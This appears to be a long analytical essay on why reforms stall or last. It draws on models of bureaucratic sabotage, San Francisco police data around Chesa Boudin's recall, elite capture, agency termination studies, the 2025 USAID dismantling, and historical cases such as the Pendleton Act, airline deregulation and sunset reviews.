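A reform that gets past voters, lobbyists and veto players still depends on people who may not want it. A council can order its permit office to put a form online, but the clerks who opposed the order will run the new service. If the service runs badly, residents will find it hard to tell whether the idea or the clerks were at fault.

### Staff who make a reform look bad

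*Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2026) shows how staff can exploit this uncertainty. In their model, a politician who favours a reform knows whether it works and decides whether to introduce it. Staff who dislike the reform then decide whether to sabotage it in secret. Sabotage has drawbacks for them, such as the risk of punishment or the discomfort of serving the public badly. Voters see how good the service is, but luck also affects it, and they can't see what the staff did. Voters then either re-elect the politician, who keeps the reform, or choose an opponent who will repeal it.

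Staff resist a reform if they dislike it enough to accept the downsides of resisting for a better chance of defeating the politician behind it. They don't resist a useless reform, because it will produce poor service anyway. This resistance is covert and works only while nobody can prove it, unlike an official's open refusal to follow an unlawful order.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how staff interference affects voters' judgement. Suppose voters think a reform is equally likely to work or fail. A working reform produces good service 80% of the time, and a failed one 20% of the time. If staff never interfere, good service raises voters' belief that the reform works from 50% to 80%, and bad service lowers it to 20%.

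Now suppose that staff resist half the time, and that resistance makes a working reform perform like a failed one. A working reform then produces good service only 50% of the time, so voters who know about the resistance learn less from the service they get. Bad service lowers their belief that the reform works only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38, and good service raises it only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71.

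The more voters like the old policy, the surer they must be that the reform works before they will re-elect the politician who introduced it. The table shows her chance of re-election after introducing a reform, compared with 50% if she keeps the old policy.

| Belief voters require | Working reform, no resistance | Working reform, resistance half the time | Failed reform, no resistance | Failed reform, voters suspect resistance |
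|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (reform is popular) | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 (voters are undecided) | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 (reform is unpopular) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

When a reform is popular, voters excuse bad service, so a politician can introduce a reform she knows to be useless and blame the staff. When it is unpopular, even good service doesn't convince voters, so she abandons a reform that works. Staff gain nothing by resisting in either case, because voters ignore the quality of service. They do gain when voters are undecided, because spoiling a working reform then cuts the politician's chance of re-election from 80% to 20%.

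The example fixes how often staff resist, but in the full model this depends on how they expect voters to react, and the results change gradually instead of jumping to 0% or 100%. The main conclusions still hold. Resistance is most likely when voters are torn, and it leads politicians both to avoid good reforms and to adopt bad ones. Both errors become more common if resisting is easy for staff and the reform is moderately popular.

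Being able to resist can even hurt the staff. If a reform is popular, they would do better to promise not to interfere, because the politician could then not use them as an excuse. But nobody would believe the promise. The model also assumes that resistance stops after the election. If voters expect it to continue, they judge every reform more strictly, because a reform that staff keep undermining is worth less to voters.

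Heo and Wirsching illustrate the scapegoating with Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis restricted what schools could teach about race and gender. After a book about the baseball player Roberto Clemente disappeared from school shelves, DeSantis accused teachers' unions of removing harmless books to discredit him. The unions opposed his laws, so they could not convincingly deny having a motive. But badly drafted laws could also have led to the book's removal.

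### Police and the recall of a prosecutor

San Francisco elected Chesa Boudin district attorney, or chief prosecutor, in 2019. He promised to hold police officers to account and charged several with using excessive force. Residents later complained that the police were ignoring crimes and telling victims that the district attorney wouldn't prosecute. On 7 June 2022, voters removed him by 55% to 45%.

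Mission Local (2026) describes police conduct during Boudin's term as essentially a wildcat strike. It reports that in May 2022 the police refused to provide a vehicle to take the suspected head of a car break-in ring to jail. His office had to call in federal officers and rent a truck for the seized goods.

In a chapter of *Criminal Justice Reform*, Yogev (2024), Anna Kyriazis, and Lauren Schechter look for a slowdown in the city's records by comparing trends in the ten weeks before the recall with those in the ten weeks after.

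| Daily measure | Average before | Average after | Weekly trend before | Weekly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that officers began themselves | 88 | 95 | −2.5 | +3.6 |
| Arrests by city police | 16.9 | 19.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| People in jail | 733 | 755 | −11 | +5 |
| Emergency calls about crime | 549 | 552 | −0.9 | −1.3 |

The first three trends reversed at the recall. Emergency calls and the crime reports that residents filed online showed no significant break, so a rise in crime probably doesn't explain the extra police work. Stops rose for traffic, property and public order offences, where officers have more choice, but didn't change significantly for violent offences, which officers can hardly ignore. Arrests and jail bookings showed no similar reversal in 2021, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely.

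The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Yogev estimates that the reversal added about 6,260 person-days in jail over ten weeks, but this assumes that the jail population would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate. Compared with the average for the previous ten weeks, the jail held about 22 more people a day, or roughly 1,550 extra person-days.

We can't tell from Yogev's data why officers slowed down. They may have wanted to influence the vote, as in Heo and Wirsching's model. They may also have thought that Boudin would drop their cases, or feared that he would prosecute them over a stop that went wrong. Prosecutors in fact dismissed a larger share of arrests after the recall, about 31% compared with 25%, but officers rarely learn what happens to the people they arrest. Fear of prosecution should have lasted until Boudin left office a month after the vote, unless officers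 assumed that his successor would drop any case against them. Yogev didn't measure the slowdown's effect on voters, so nobody knows whether it caused Boudin to lose.

New York University's Public Safety Lab and the San Francisco Chronicle found that traffic stops rose 30% and public order stops rose 20% after Boudin's successor took over, according to Talking Points Memo. These figures support the claim that police activity increased, but they concern the same city and the same change of prosecutor as the earlier evidence.

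Research on other cities suggests caution about generalising from San Francisco. Epp and Walker, in *The George Floyd Effect*, found that police in four cities also pulled back after the protests of 2020, when there was no recall to influence. Public safety did not clearly suffer, and some aspects of policing improved. Good Authority's *When a new district attorney takes office, police kill fewer people* describes a study of prosecutor elections. Police killed fewer people after a new district attorney took over, regardless of that person's party or platform, but arrest rates did not change. The police response in San Francisco may therefore reflect an unusually bitter conflict rather than the way police normally treat a reformer.

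### Elites who replace the power they lose

Police officers have influence because they deliver a service. Landowners and other wealthy elites can undo a reform by other means. The political replacement effect explains why rulers try to block a change, but an elite that fails to block it can still try to offset it afterwards.

Bolivia had 11 constitutions in the nineteenth century, yet it abolished its last form of official forced labour only in 1952. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain this mixture of change and continuity by distinguishing de jure power, which comes from formal rules such as voting laws, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise.

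In their model, landowners and workers struggle in every period over whether the market sets wages or landowners hold them down. There are few landowners, so each gains enough from low wages to be willing to pay for political influence, as in Olson's account of small groups. Democracy strengthens the workers, and the landowners respond by spending more on lobbying, bribes or armed men.

Suppose low wages are worth 100 to the landowners, and their chance of winning depends on how far their spending exceeds the workers' strength. Under a dictatorship they spend 20 and win 70% of the time. They spend no more than that because another unit would bring in less than it costs. If the vote adds 15 to the workers' strength, the landowners raise their spending to 35 for the same reason, and they again win 70% of the time. The workers now have the vote but no better chance of higher wages, and the country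 wastes an extra 15 on the struggle.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance and treat it as a special case. The elite can offset only part of the reform if democracy limits the use of private armies, or if wage rules take time to change back. If elections are harder to abolish than wage rules are to alter, the country may remain a democracy for decades while its economic rules favour the elite. They call this a captured democracy. A modest increase in the workers' formal power may even lead the elite to fight harder, because losing control would hurt it more in future, but a large enough increase can make democracy permanent.

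Acemoglu and Robinson's main American example is the South after the Civil War. Slavery ended, but large plantations with poorly paid, uneducated workers remained, and the region stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. They attribute this to planters' control of the party system, threats of violence and policies that made it hard for workers to move. Southern states also took the vote from most Black men. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests.

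The example shows that an elite can use de facto power to win back de jure power. It is weaker evidence that planters' political efforts kept wages low, because most freed people also started with no land and little schooling. Wages might have stayed low for a generation even if the planters had done nothing. A better test would measure what elites spent on influence before and after a reform, but bribes and threats leave few records.

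### Changes that exist only on paper

An organisation can also adopt a reform in full and carry on as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, not because the structures improve the work. A school with certified teachers and an official curriculum looks like a proper school, which helps it get money and pupils. But the teaching in its classrooms may have little to do with the certificates or the curriculum. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from actual work decoupling.

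Suppose the council requires every office to have a digital service plan and a digital manager. The head of the permit office writes the plan and gives the title to one of her nine clerks, who keeps stamping forms at the counter. An auditor who checks for a plan and a manager will find both. The council could test whether the service had changed by counting the permits residents obtain online, but Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations whose formal structure doesn't match their work avoid close inspection, and that outsiders often let them.

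James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found the same pattern in business. Many large American companies announced they would buy back their own shares, which investors like, and then didn't. This was more common where executives had more power over the board, which suggests self-interest was part of the reason.

But organizations can decouple in good faith. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that outside demands often conflict with one another or with efficient work. A hospital facing demands from an insurer, a regulator and a professional body may be able to treat its patients only by meeting some of those demands just on paper. If the new rule is bad, decoupling may also limit the harm it does.

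### Rules that harden on the way down

Some reforms fail because officials do more than the law requires. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives the example of the Federal Information Security Management Act, which governs how American agencies protect their software and data. According to Pahlka, the act provides about 300 security controls, from which a competent team should choose the ones that suit its system. In practice, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can release anything. This can delay a release by months or even years and takes time away from testing, which does more for security.

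The team needs approval from several layers of managers, most of whom lack the expertise to judge which controls matter. If a manager accepts a shorter list and hackers break in, critics will point to the missing controls, even if those controls had nothing to do with the attack, but nobody will blame the manager for a year's delay. Compliance officers have the same incentive, and one refusal is enough to stop a release. If six people each have an 80% chance of accepting the shorter list, all six will accept it only about 26% of the time.

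These officials behave like Tsebelis's veto players, whose agreement is needed for any change, except that none of them needs to oppose the law's purpose. The team sees the error but cannot act on it. Its superiors are protecting themselves only from blame for a decision they aren't equipped to judge. More training might help them, and so might a rule that made somebody answerable for delays.

Pahlka sees the same process in federal hiring. Laws meant to end patronage led agencies to let only personnel staff screen applicants, since experts in the field might be biased. In 2017, Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel office rejected him because it didn't recognise the programming tools on his résumé as relevant experience. He got the job only after increasingly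 senior officials intervened, so he had to rely on connections, which the process was designed to prevent.

Pahlka's essay argues from cases like these and doesn't count how many agencies impose every control. Some of the rigidity also comes from official rules rather than nervous managers, because standards issued under the act set minimum controls for systems at different levels of risk. That still fits her argument that a flexible law becomes stricter as each level of government interprets it.

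### Which reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argued that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one.

Airline deregulation lasted. Before 1978, a federal board controlled fares and routes. Congress removed these controls and then closed the board, so airlines that wanted protection no longer had an agency to lobby. New airlines entered the market, and old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Congress never restored the old controls, even though many airlines later went bankrupt and passengers complained about the service.

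The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did little to change the politics of taxation. It cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and closed many tax breaks to pay for the cut. But the same congressional committees could still grant new breaks when the same lobbyists asked for them. By 1993 the top rate had risen to 39.6%, and Congress had begun adding tax breaks again.

Farm policy followed a similar course. In 1996, Congress replaced subsidies that rose when crop prices fell with payments that didn't depend on prices and were supposed to shrink over time. Prices fell sharply two years later. Farmers still had their lobby and their allies in Congress. Congress voted them emergency aid, then brought back price-linked subsidies in 2002.

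Patashnik chose these cases knowing how they had turned out, and a weak coalition is easier to spot after a reform has collapsed than on the day it passes. Reformers can still use his argument to check in advance whether the old policy's supporters will have an office to lobby and whether anyone will soon have money at stake in the new policy. But having money at stake leads people to defend bad policies just as well. Drivers who had borrowed to buy taxi licences defended the limit on taxis because their investment depended on it.

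## What has corrected entrenched institutions?

Closing a failing body, as Congress did with the board that controlled air fares, is the most drastic correction a government can make. Many people think it hardly ever happens. Ronald Reagan said in 1964 that a government bureau was the nearest thing to eternal life on this earth.

### How long public bodies last

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in 1976. He found that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created after 1945 and reported that 62% had ended by 1997. However, his own totals, 251 of 426, give 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 New Deal bodies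 set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 16 still existed in 2007.

All these findings could be true of the same government. Suppose a country has 100 permanent agencies and founds four more each year, each of which lasts five years. At any time, 120 agencies exist. By 1973, 20 of the 120 agencies that existed in 1923, about 17%, will have gone. But of the 200 agencies founded in those fifty years, 180, or 90%, will have gone. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. He also looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

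The figures also depend on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis leaves out agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger body. But he counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on with part of the work. Boin and colleagues count mergers and splits as deaths, so merging two bureaus under a new name makes two deaths and one birth, even if all the staff keep doing the same work. Counting reorganisations as deaths may help explain why Glor (2013), a review of studies of many kinds of organisation, found a higher average death rate in the American federal government than among private firms.

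Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure peaks about five years after it starts work. Downs had thought the risk was highest at the start and fell from then on. Carpenter and Lewis argue that the peak comes later because politicians need time to judge a new agency, which seldom makes the news. Politicians also hesitate because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse. Severance pay, relocation and favours to the agency's supporters all cost money, which would explain why Congress closed fewer agencies when deficits were high. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that worked at some distance from ministers and found that heavily indebted governments instead closed more of them.

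Lewis found that an American agency's risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency began. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled the White House and Congress when the agency began and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. But political turnover doesn't explain every closure. In Greasley and Hanretty's British data, a change of governing party made no difference. And of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so when the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress, while Reagan's administration closed none.

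Abolishing an agency also does not necessarily correct its faults. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. A faulty rule can survive such a transfer. Closing an agency can also remove people who were finding errors. In the 1950s the agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, ended the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose forecasts of cotton prices had angered members of Congress and whose community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. American naval gunnery, by contrast, improved after 1902 while the Bureau of Ordnance remained in place.

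### The American closures of 2025

In 2025 Donald Trump's administration set out to dismantle several bodies without waiting for Congress to repeal the laws behind them. The largest was the US Agency for International Development (USAID). A Democratic president and Congress had founded it in 1961, and Republicans now held the White House and both chambers, the combination Lewis had found most dangerous for an agency. But USAID also had legal protection, because Congress had made it an independent establishment by statute in 1998. The president's last authority to reorganise it expired in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service.

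In January 2025 an executive order paused foreign aid for a review. Six weeks later the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, some 5,200 contracts, after the review. To review every programme in that time, officials would have had to judge about 150 a day. Nearly all of the agency's 10,000 staff lost their jobs, and in July the State Department took over what was left. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, point out that aid has continued and that USAID still exists in law, but they think the agency is unlikely to return in any similar form.

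The courts have so far done little to restore USAID. One judge let the government remove most of the staff and said the unions should pursue their complaint through employment-law channels, partly because "the agency is still standing" (TRT World's *Judge allows Trump administration to move forward with USAID layoffs*). In August 2025 an appeals court ruled two to one that aid groups could not sue over the withheld money and that only Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could (TRT World's *US appeals court allows Trump to cut billions in foreign aid*). The judges later amended their opinion to leave room for other claims. A suit over the mass cancellations is continuing with 15 claims (Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*).

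The administration also used a "pocket rescission", asking Congress to cancel spending so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. The GAO considers this illegal, but the Supreme Court declined to block the cancellation of $4.9 billion in foreign aid, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026). In September 2026 Trump used the same method on mostly domestic programmes.

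The majority in Congress accepted much of USAID's closure without voting to abolish the agency. Some members proposed bills to abolish it and others to protect it. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $7.9 billion of foreign affairs funding, most of which would have gone to USAID, the Congressional Research Service reports.

Two other bodies did better in court. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, which gives grants to libraries, survived through an April 2026 settlement that withdrew the previous year's layoffs (Associated Press' *Plaintiffs settle with Trump administration, halting cuts to agency* (2026)). A month earlier, a judge voided everything Kari Lake had done while running the parent agency of broadcaster Voice of America, including more than 1,000 layoffs, though she planned to appeal (NPR's *U.S. Judge says Kari Lake broke law in overseeing Voice of America* (2026)). Winning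 in court doesn't restore everything. Straight Arrow News' *Librarians, union settle with Trump administration over federal IMLS cuts* reports that some staff had already left the field, and that the White House's proposed 2027 budget would remove the library agency's funding.

Closing USAID did not necessarily correct it. Trump and other critics called the agency wasteful and badly run. Some of its programmes may well have been, but correcting them would have required someone to establish which ones. IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the GAO found that the State Department had no documented guidance for making consistent decisions about the $52.1 billion in awards it had inherited, and that its records were incomplete or inaccurate. Associated Press' *What to know about USAID* links deaths in several countries to the cuts, a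 link the government denies. It also reports that many people who collected data on deaths lost their jobs in the cuts, so the full effect may never be known. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to investigate.

### The US civil service law of 1883

For most of the nineteenth century, American parties rewarded their workers with government jobs. A new president's supporters took over jobs in post offices and customs houses, and the party collected part of their salaries for the next campaign. Senators and local party leaders resisted reform because their organisations depended on those jobs and contributions.

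In July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republicans owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. Garfield died that September, but Congress passed no civil service reform for more than a year. Then the Republicans lost the House in the November 1882 elections, and within weeks the outgoing Congress passed the Pendleton Act. The act introduced competitive exams for some federal jobs and barred parties from forcing officials to contribute money.

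Public anger was one reason for the hurry. Another, according to the historian Ari Hoogenboom, was that many Republicans expected to lose the presidency in 1884 and wanted to keep their own appointees in office. The law covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first, but presidents could add more by order, and people already in those jobs generally kept them without taking the exam. This gave a departing president a good reason to extend the law. Grover Cleveland added the railway mail service shortly before Benjamin Harrison succeeded him in 1889. Harrison's administration postponed the order for several weeks and replaced many of the Democrats in the meantime. By 1910 the law covered more than half of all federal jobs, largely because politicians of both parties had protected their own people.

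The results were mixed. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found that post offices under the new rules made fewer delivery errors and handled more mail per worker. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found that customs houses got better-qualified staff who stayed longer, but did not collect revenue more cheaply. The customs houses also hired more people into jobs exempt from the exam.

### Britain's Parliament Act of 1911

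The House of Lords could reject any bill that the House of Commons passed, and its large Conservative majority used this power mainly against Liberal governments. In November 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes to pay for pensions and battleships. The Liberals couldn't simply legislate to end the veto, because the Lords could veto that bill too.

An election in January 1910 left the Liberals dependent on Irish and Labour members, who also wanted to end the veto. In November King George V privately promised the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that if the Liberals won another election he would create enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives. The Liberals stayed in power after the December election. The Conservative peers would now lose their absolute veto whatever they did, and they would also lose their majority if they resisted. On 10 August 1911 the Lords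 passed the bill by 131 votes to 114, and the king never had to create the peers.

Settling let the peers keep powers they could use, an incentive the king in Acemoglu and Robinson's model lacks. Under the act they could delay most bills for about two years, but money bills for only a month. They also kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, so a government can't use its Commons majority to avoid the next election. Popper would presumably have approved of this veto, since he thought no majority should be able to make a government irremovable.

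The Parliament Act 1911 limited the House of Lords' veto but did not change the chamber's membership. Its preamble stated an intention to replace the Lords with a chamber chosen on a popular basis, yet most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. Once the Commons could get its bills through, governments had much less reason to spend time on replacing the Lords.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

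From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civil nuclear power and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license. The commission, the industry and a friendly congressional committee defended this arrangement for years. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts revised an estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, but the commission did not release the results until 1973.

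Outsiders gradually brought such doubts into the open. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was failing to apply a new environmental law properly. In public hearings over the next two years, critics of nuclear power drew out disagreements among the commission's experts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Then the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 made energy research urgent. Supporters of nuclear power wanted a larger research agency, while critics wanted an independent regulator. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the commission into these two agencies, so supporters could accept the change without losing much.

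The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the old body's regulatory staff and most of its rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced some of the regulator's work. Separating promotion from regulation had removed a conflict of interest, but the staff kept the assumptions they had learned under it. Critics have since accused the regulator of being too cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that licensing would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

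### The chairman who helped abolish his own board

Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. Most of the large airlines and their unions wanted to keep the system.

The best evidence against it came from airlines that the board didn't regulate because they flew only within California or Texas. Senate hearings led by Edward Kennedy in 1975 showed that these airlines charged roughly half as much as regulated ones for trips of similar length. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, chairman of the board. Kahn used the board's existing powers to allow discount fares and open routes before Congress changed the law. Passengers filled the planes, and airline profits rose in 1978. United, the largest airline, had already endorsed deregulation.

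This trial removed much of the uncertainty that, in Fernandez and Rodrik's theory, makes people vote against reforms they would gain from. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares in 1993 were 22% lower than they would have been under regulation. The timing was lucky, however, because the trial might have looked like a failure if fuel prices had doubled in 1978 instead of 1979.

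Kahn's conduct is hard to explain if all officials want larger budgets, as Niskanen first assumed. But unlike most career officials, Kahn could abolish his own employer without endangering his career, because he had a professorship at Cornell to return to and a reputation among economists that didn't depend on the board.

### Crises and outside sponsors

Crises make delay more damaging to incumbents and faults harder to deny, so they can weaken two barriers to reform: self-interest and the failure to see an error. But they don't ensure that the right reform passes. Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody (2005) studied financial regulation in 35 countries between 1973 and 1996 and found that governments were more likely to free their financial systems after a balance-of-payments crisis, but more likely to tighten control after a banking crisis. Much depends on which reforms people have already prepared.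 Reformers had drafted a version of the Pendleton bill before Guiteau shot President Garfield, and even after the shooting, it took an election defeat to get Congress to act on it.

An outside sponsor helps people who see an error but lack the authority to correct it. Theodore Roosevelt helped Sims in this way. Carter gave Kahn the post he needed, and George V let Asquith make a threat he could not have made alone. But sponsors die, lose elections or turn to other matters, so the correction has to last without their support.

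Congress found a more lasting form of outside help for closing military bases. Members defended the bases in their own districts, and after 1977 the Pentagon closed hardly any large ones. Under a 1988 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, which Congress could reject only as a whole. Members could no longer trade votes to save individual bases, and five rounds closed hundreds of sites. Most members already agreed that the country had too many bases, and the commission addressed their inability to act on that. The process fails when Congress won't start it, and there has been no round since 2005.

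### Rival bodies

A rival mainly helps people see an error, because it gives them something to compare the incumbent with. Without the cheap flights inside California, the board's defenders could have kept claiming that air travel had to be expensive. Rivals can also threaten an incumbent's income, which gives it less reason to leave a known fault alone.

In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts partly on price, and nobody published their death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed the prices. Zack Cooper and colleagues (2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster where hospitals had more competitors, although other researchers disputed their methods. If both findings are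 right, competition corrected faults that buyers could see, but it increased heart attack deaths when death rates were unpublished.

### Paying the losers

Compensation addresses self-interest directly and is the obvious way out of Tullock's trap. Australia tried it with dairy farmers. State governments had kept the price of drinking milk high, and in 2000 they all removed their controls. The federal government promised the farmers about 1.6 billion Australian dollars over eight years, an average of about 125,000 dollars for each of roughly 13,000 farms.

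Nearly nine in ten of the Victorian dairy farmers who voted on the change supported it. Victoria produced milk more cheaply than the other states, and they could not keep its milk out, so they had little choice but to follow its decision. Because an act of parliament provided for the payments, farmers could rely on them.

Shoppers funded the payments through a levy of 11 cents on every litre of drinking milk, which lasted until 2009. For more than eight years, the levy offset part of their savings from cheaper milk. The payments also didn't keep people in dairying. About 5,000 farms had stopped producing milk by the time the levy ended, partly because of drought.

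Compensation for people who lose from a reform may never be paid, or it may continue long after it was meant to end. The Airline Deregulation Act promised help to airline workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never funded the programme. The act also subsidised flights to small towns to win over their representatives. Those subsidies were meant to last ten years but are still running, and they cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

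### Sunset reviews

A sunset clause makes an agency expire on a set date unless its supporters pass a bill to renew it. Without one, the agency continues unless its opponents can get a bill past everyone with the power to block it. Sunset clauses help most when people agree that something should change but never find time for it. The review before the deadline may also uncover faults that nobody had looked for.

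Texas has one of the longest records of setting expiry dates for state agencies. Under a 1977 law, most agencies expire after about 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each one first. By the early 2020s the process had abolished around 90 agencies, but more than half passed their work to other bodies. Most agencies survive with amended rules, which may be a more useful result than abolition.

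Sunset clauses seem to shorten an agency's life only modestly. Of the 63 New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, the 11 with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the rest. Some of that gap probably exists because founders put such clauses in bodies they already expected to be temporary.

Sunset reviews are less effective against organised interests, because the people with most at stake turn up to defend the rules. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which an American state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states had sunset laws.

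An expiry deadline can also give politicians leverage to push unrelated legislation. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was about to expire, though hardly anyone wanted to abolish it. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the bill to renew it and several other agencies to force a special session on a bill about which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the board there, but the toilet bill failed.

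### Independent investigation in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and barely cleared the same ridge. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report near misses, but it could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 it arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports and remove names and other identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The system has received about two million reports.

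At about the same time, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, out of the Department of Transportation so that the board could freely criticise the FAA, the regulator in that department. The board doesn't license, fine or prosecute anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so people have less to lose by telling it the truth. The postmasters had no independent investigator to demand Fujitsu's error log.

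These arrangements address the failure to see or admit mistakes. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, cockpit warning systems and training contributed to this safety record, so nobody can say how much of it is due to reporting and investigation.

But neither NASA nor the safety board can order anyone to act. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the board reported that, in data from October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and airliners near that airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were much closer. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

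## When does resistance to change protect the public?

In September 1960 an American drug company asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The law let the company start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the safety data were poor and kept sending it back as incomplete, despite the company's repeated complaints. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases occurred in the United States.

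Kelsey must have looked to the company much like the head of a permit office who asks for one more study, but the data she wanted could have changed her decision.

### What a delay is worth

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that old institutions contain more practical experience than any one reformer has, so people should be very cautious about tearing them down. He also accepted that a state must be able to change. G. K. Chesterton argued more narrowly in *The Thing* (1929) that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why somebody built it before he removes it.

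Neither argument establishes how long a government should wait. Suppose a country is equally likely to gain 10 a year or lose 8 a year from a reform over the next 20 years. The government can adopt the reform now or wait a year, perhaps while one region tries it.

| Situation | Expected value of adopting now | Expected value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reform is permanent, and the trial shows whether it works | 20 | 95 |
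| Reform can end after a year, and the trial shows whether it works | 96 | 95 |
| Reform is permanent, and nobody learns anything by waiting | 20 | 19 |

If a permanent reform is equally likely to gain 200 or lose 160, adopting it now is worth (200 − 160)/2, or 20. Waiting for the trial gives up a year of possible benefits but avoids the whole loss if the reform fails, so it is worth 190/2, or 95. If the government can repeal the reform after a year, a failure loses only 8, and starting at once is worth slightly more than waiting, at (200 − 8)/2, or 96. Waiting is therefore valuable when a mistake is hard to undo and the delay will provide useful information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, writing about building projects that destroy natural areas.

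Officials who want to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and by when. Chesterton's rule, that nobody should remove a fence until they know why it was put up, needs a deadline too, because sometimes nobody remembers the reason, or the only people who know it are those who profit from the fence. Delay also harms people who are hard to identify. If Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, had held up a good drug for a year, the patients who suffered would probably never have known that the delay was responsible.

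### Promises that are hard to break

A body that is hard to overrule can also make a government's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson's king refuses a pension because nobody could force his successors to pay it, and governments have a similar problem with inflation. If a government promises 2% inflation and unions agree to wages on that basis, it could then cut interest rates before an election and let inflation reach 5%, which would make labour cheaper and encourage firms to hire. Unions that foresee this will demand an extra 3% from the start, so the country gets higher inflation but no extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out this problem in 1977. The usual remedy is to leave interest rates to a central bank whose governor the government can't easily dismiss.

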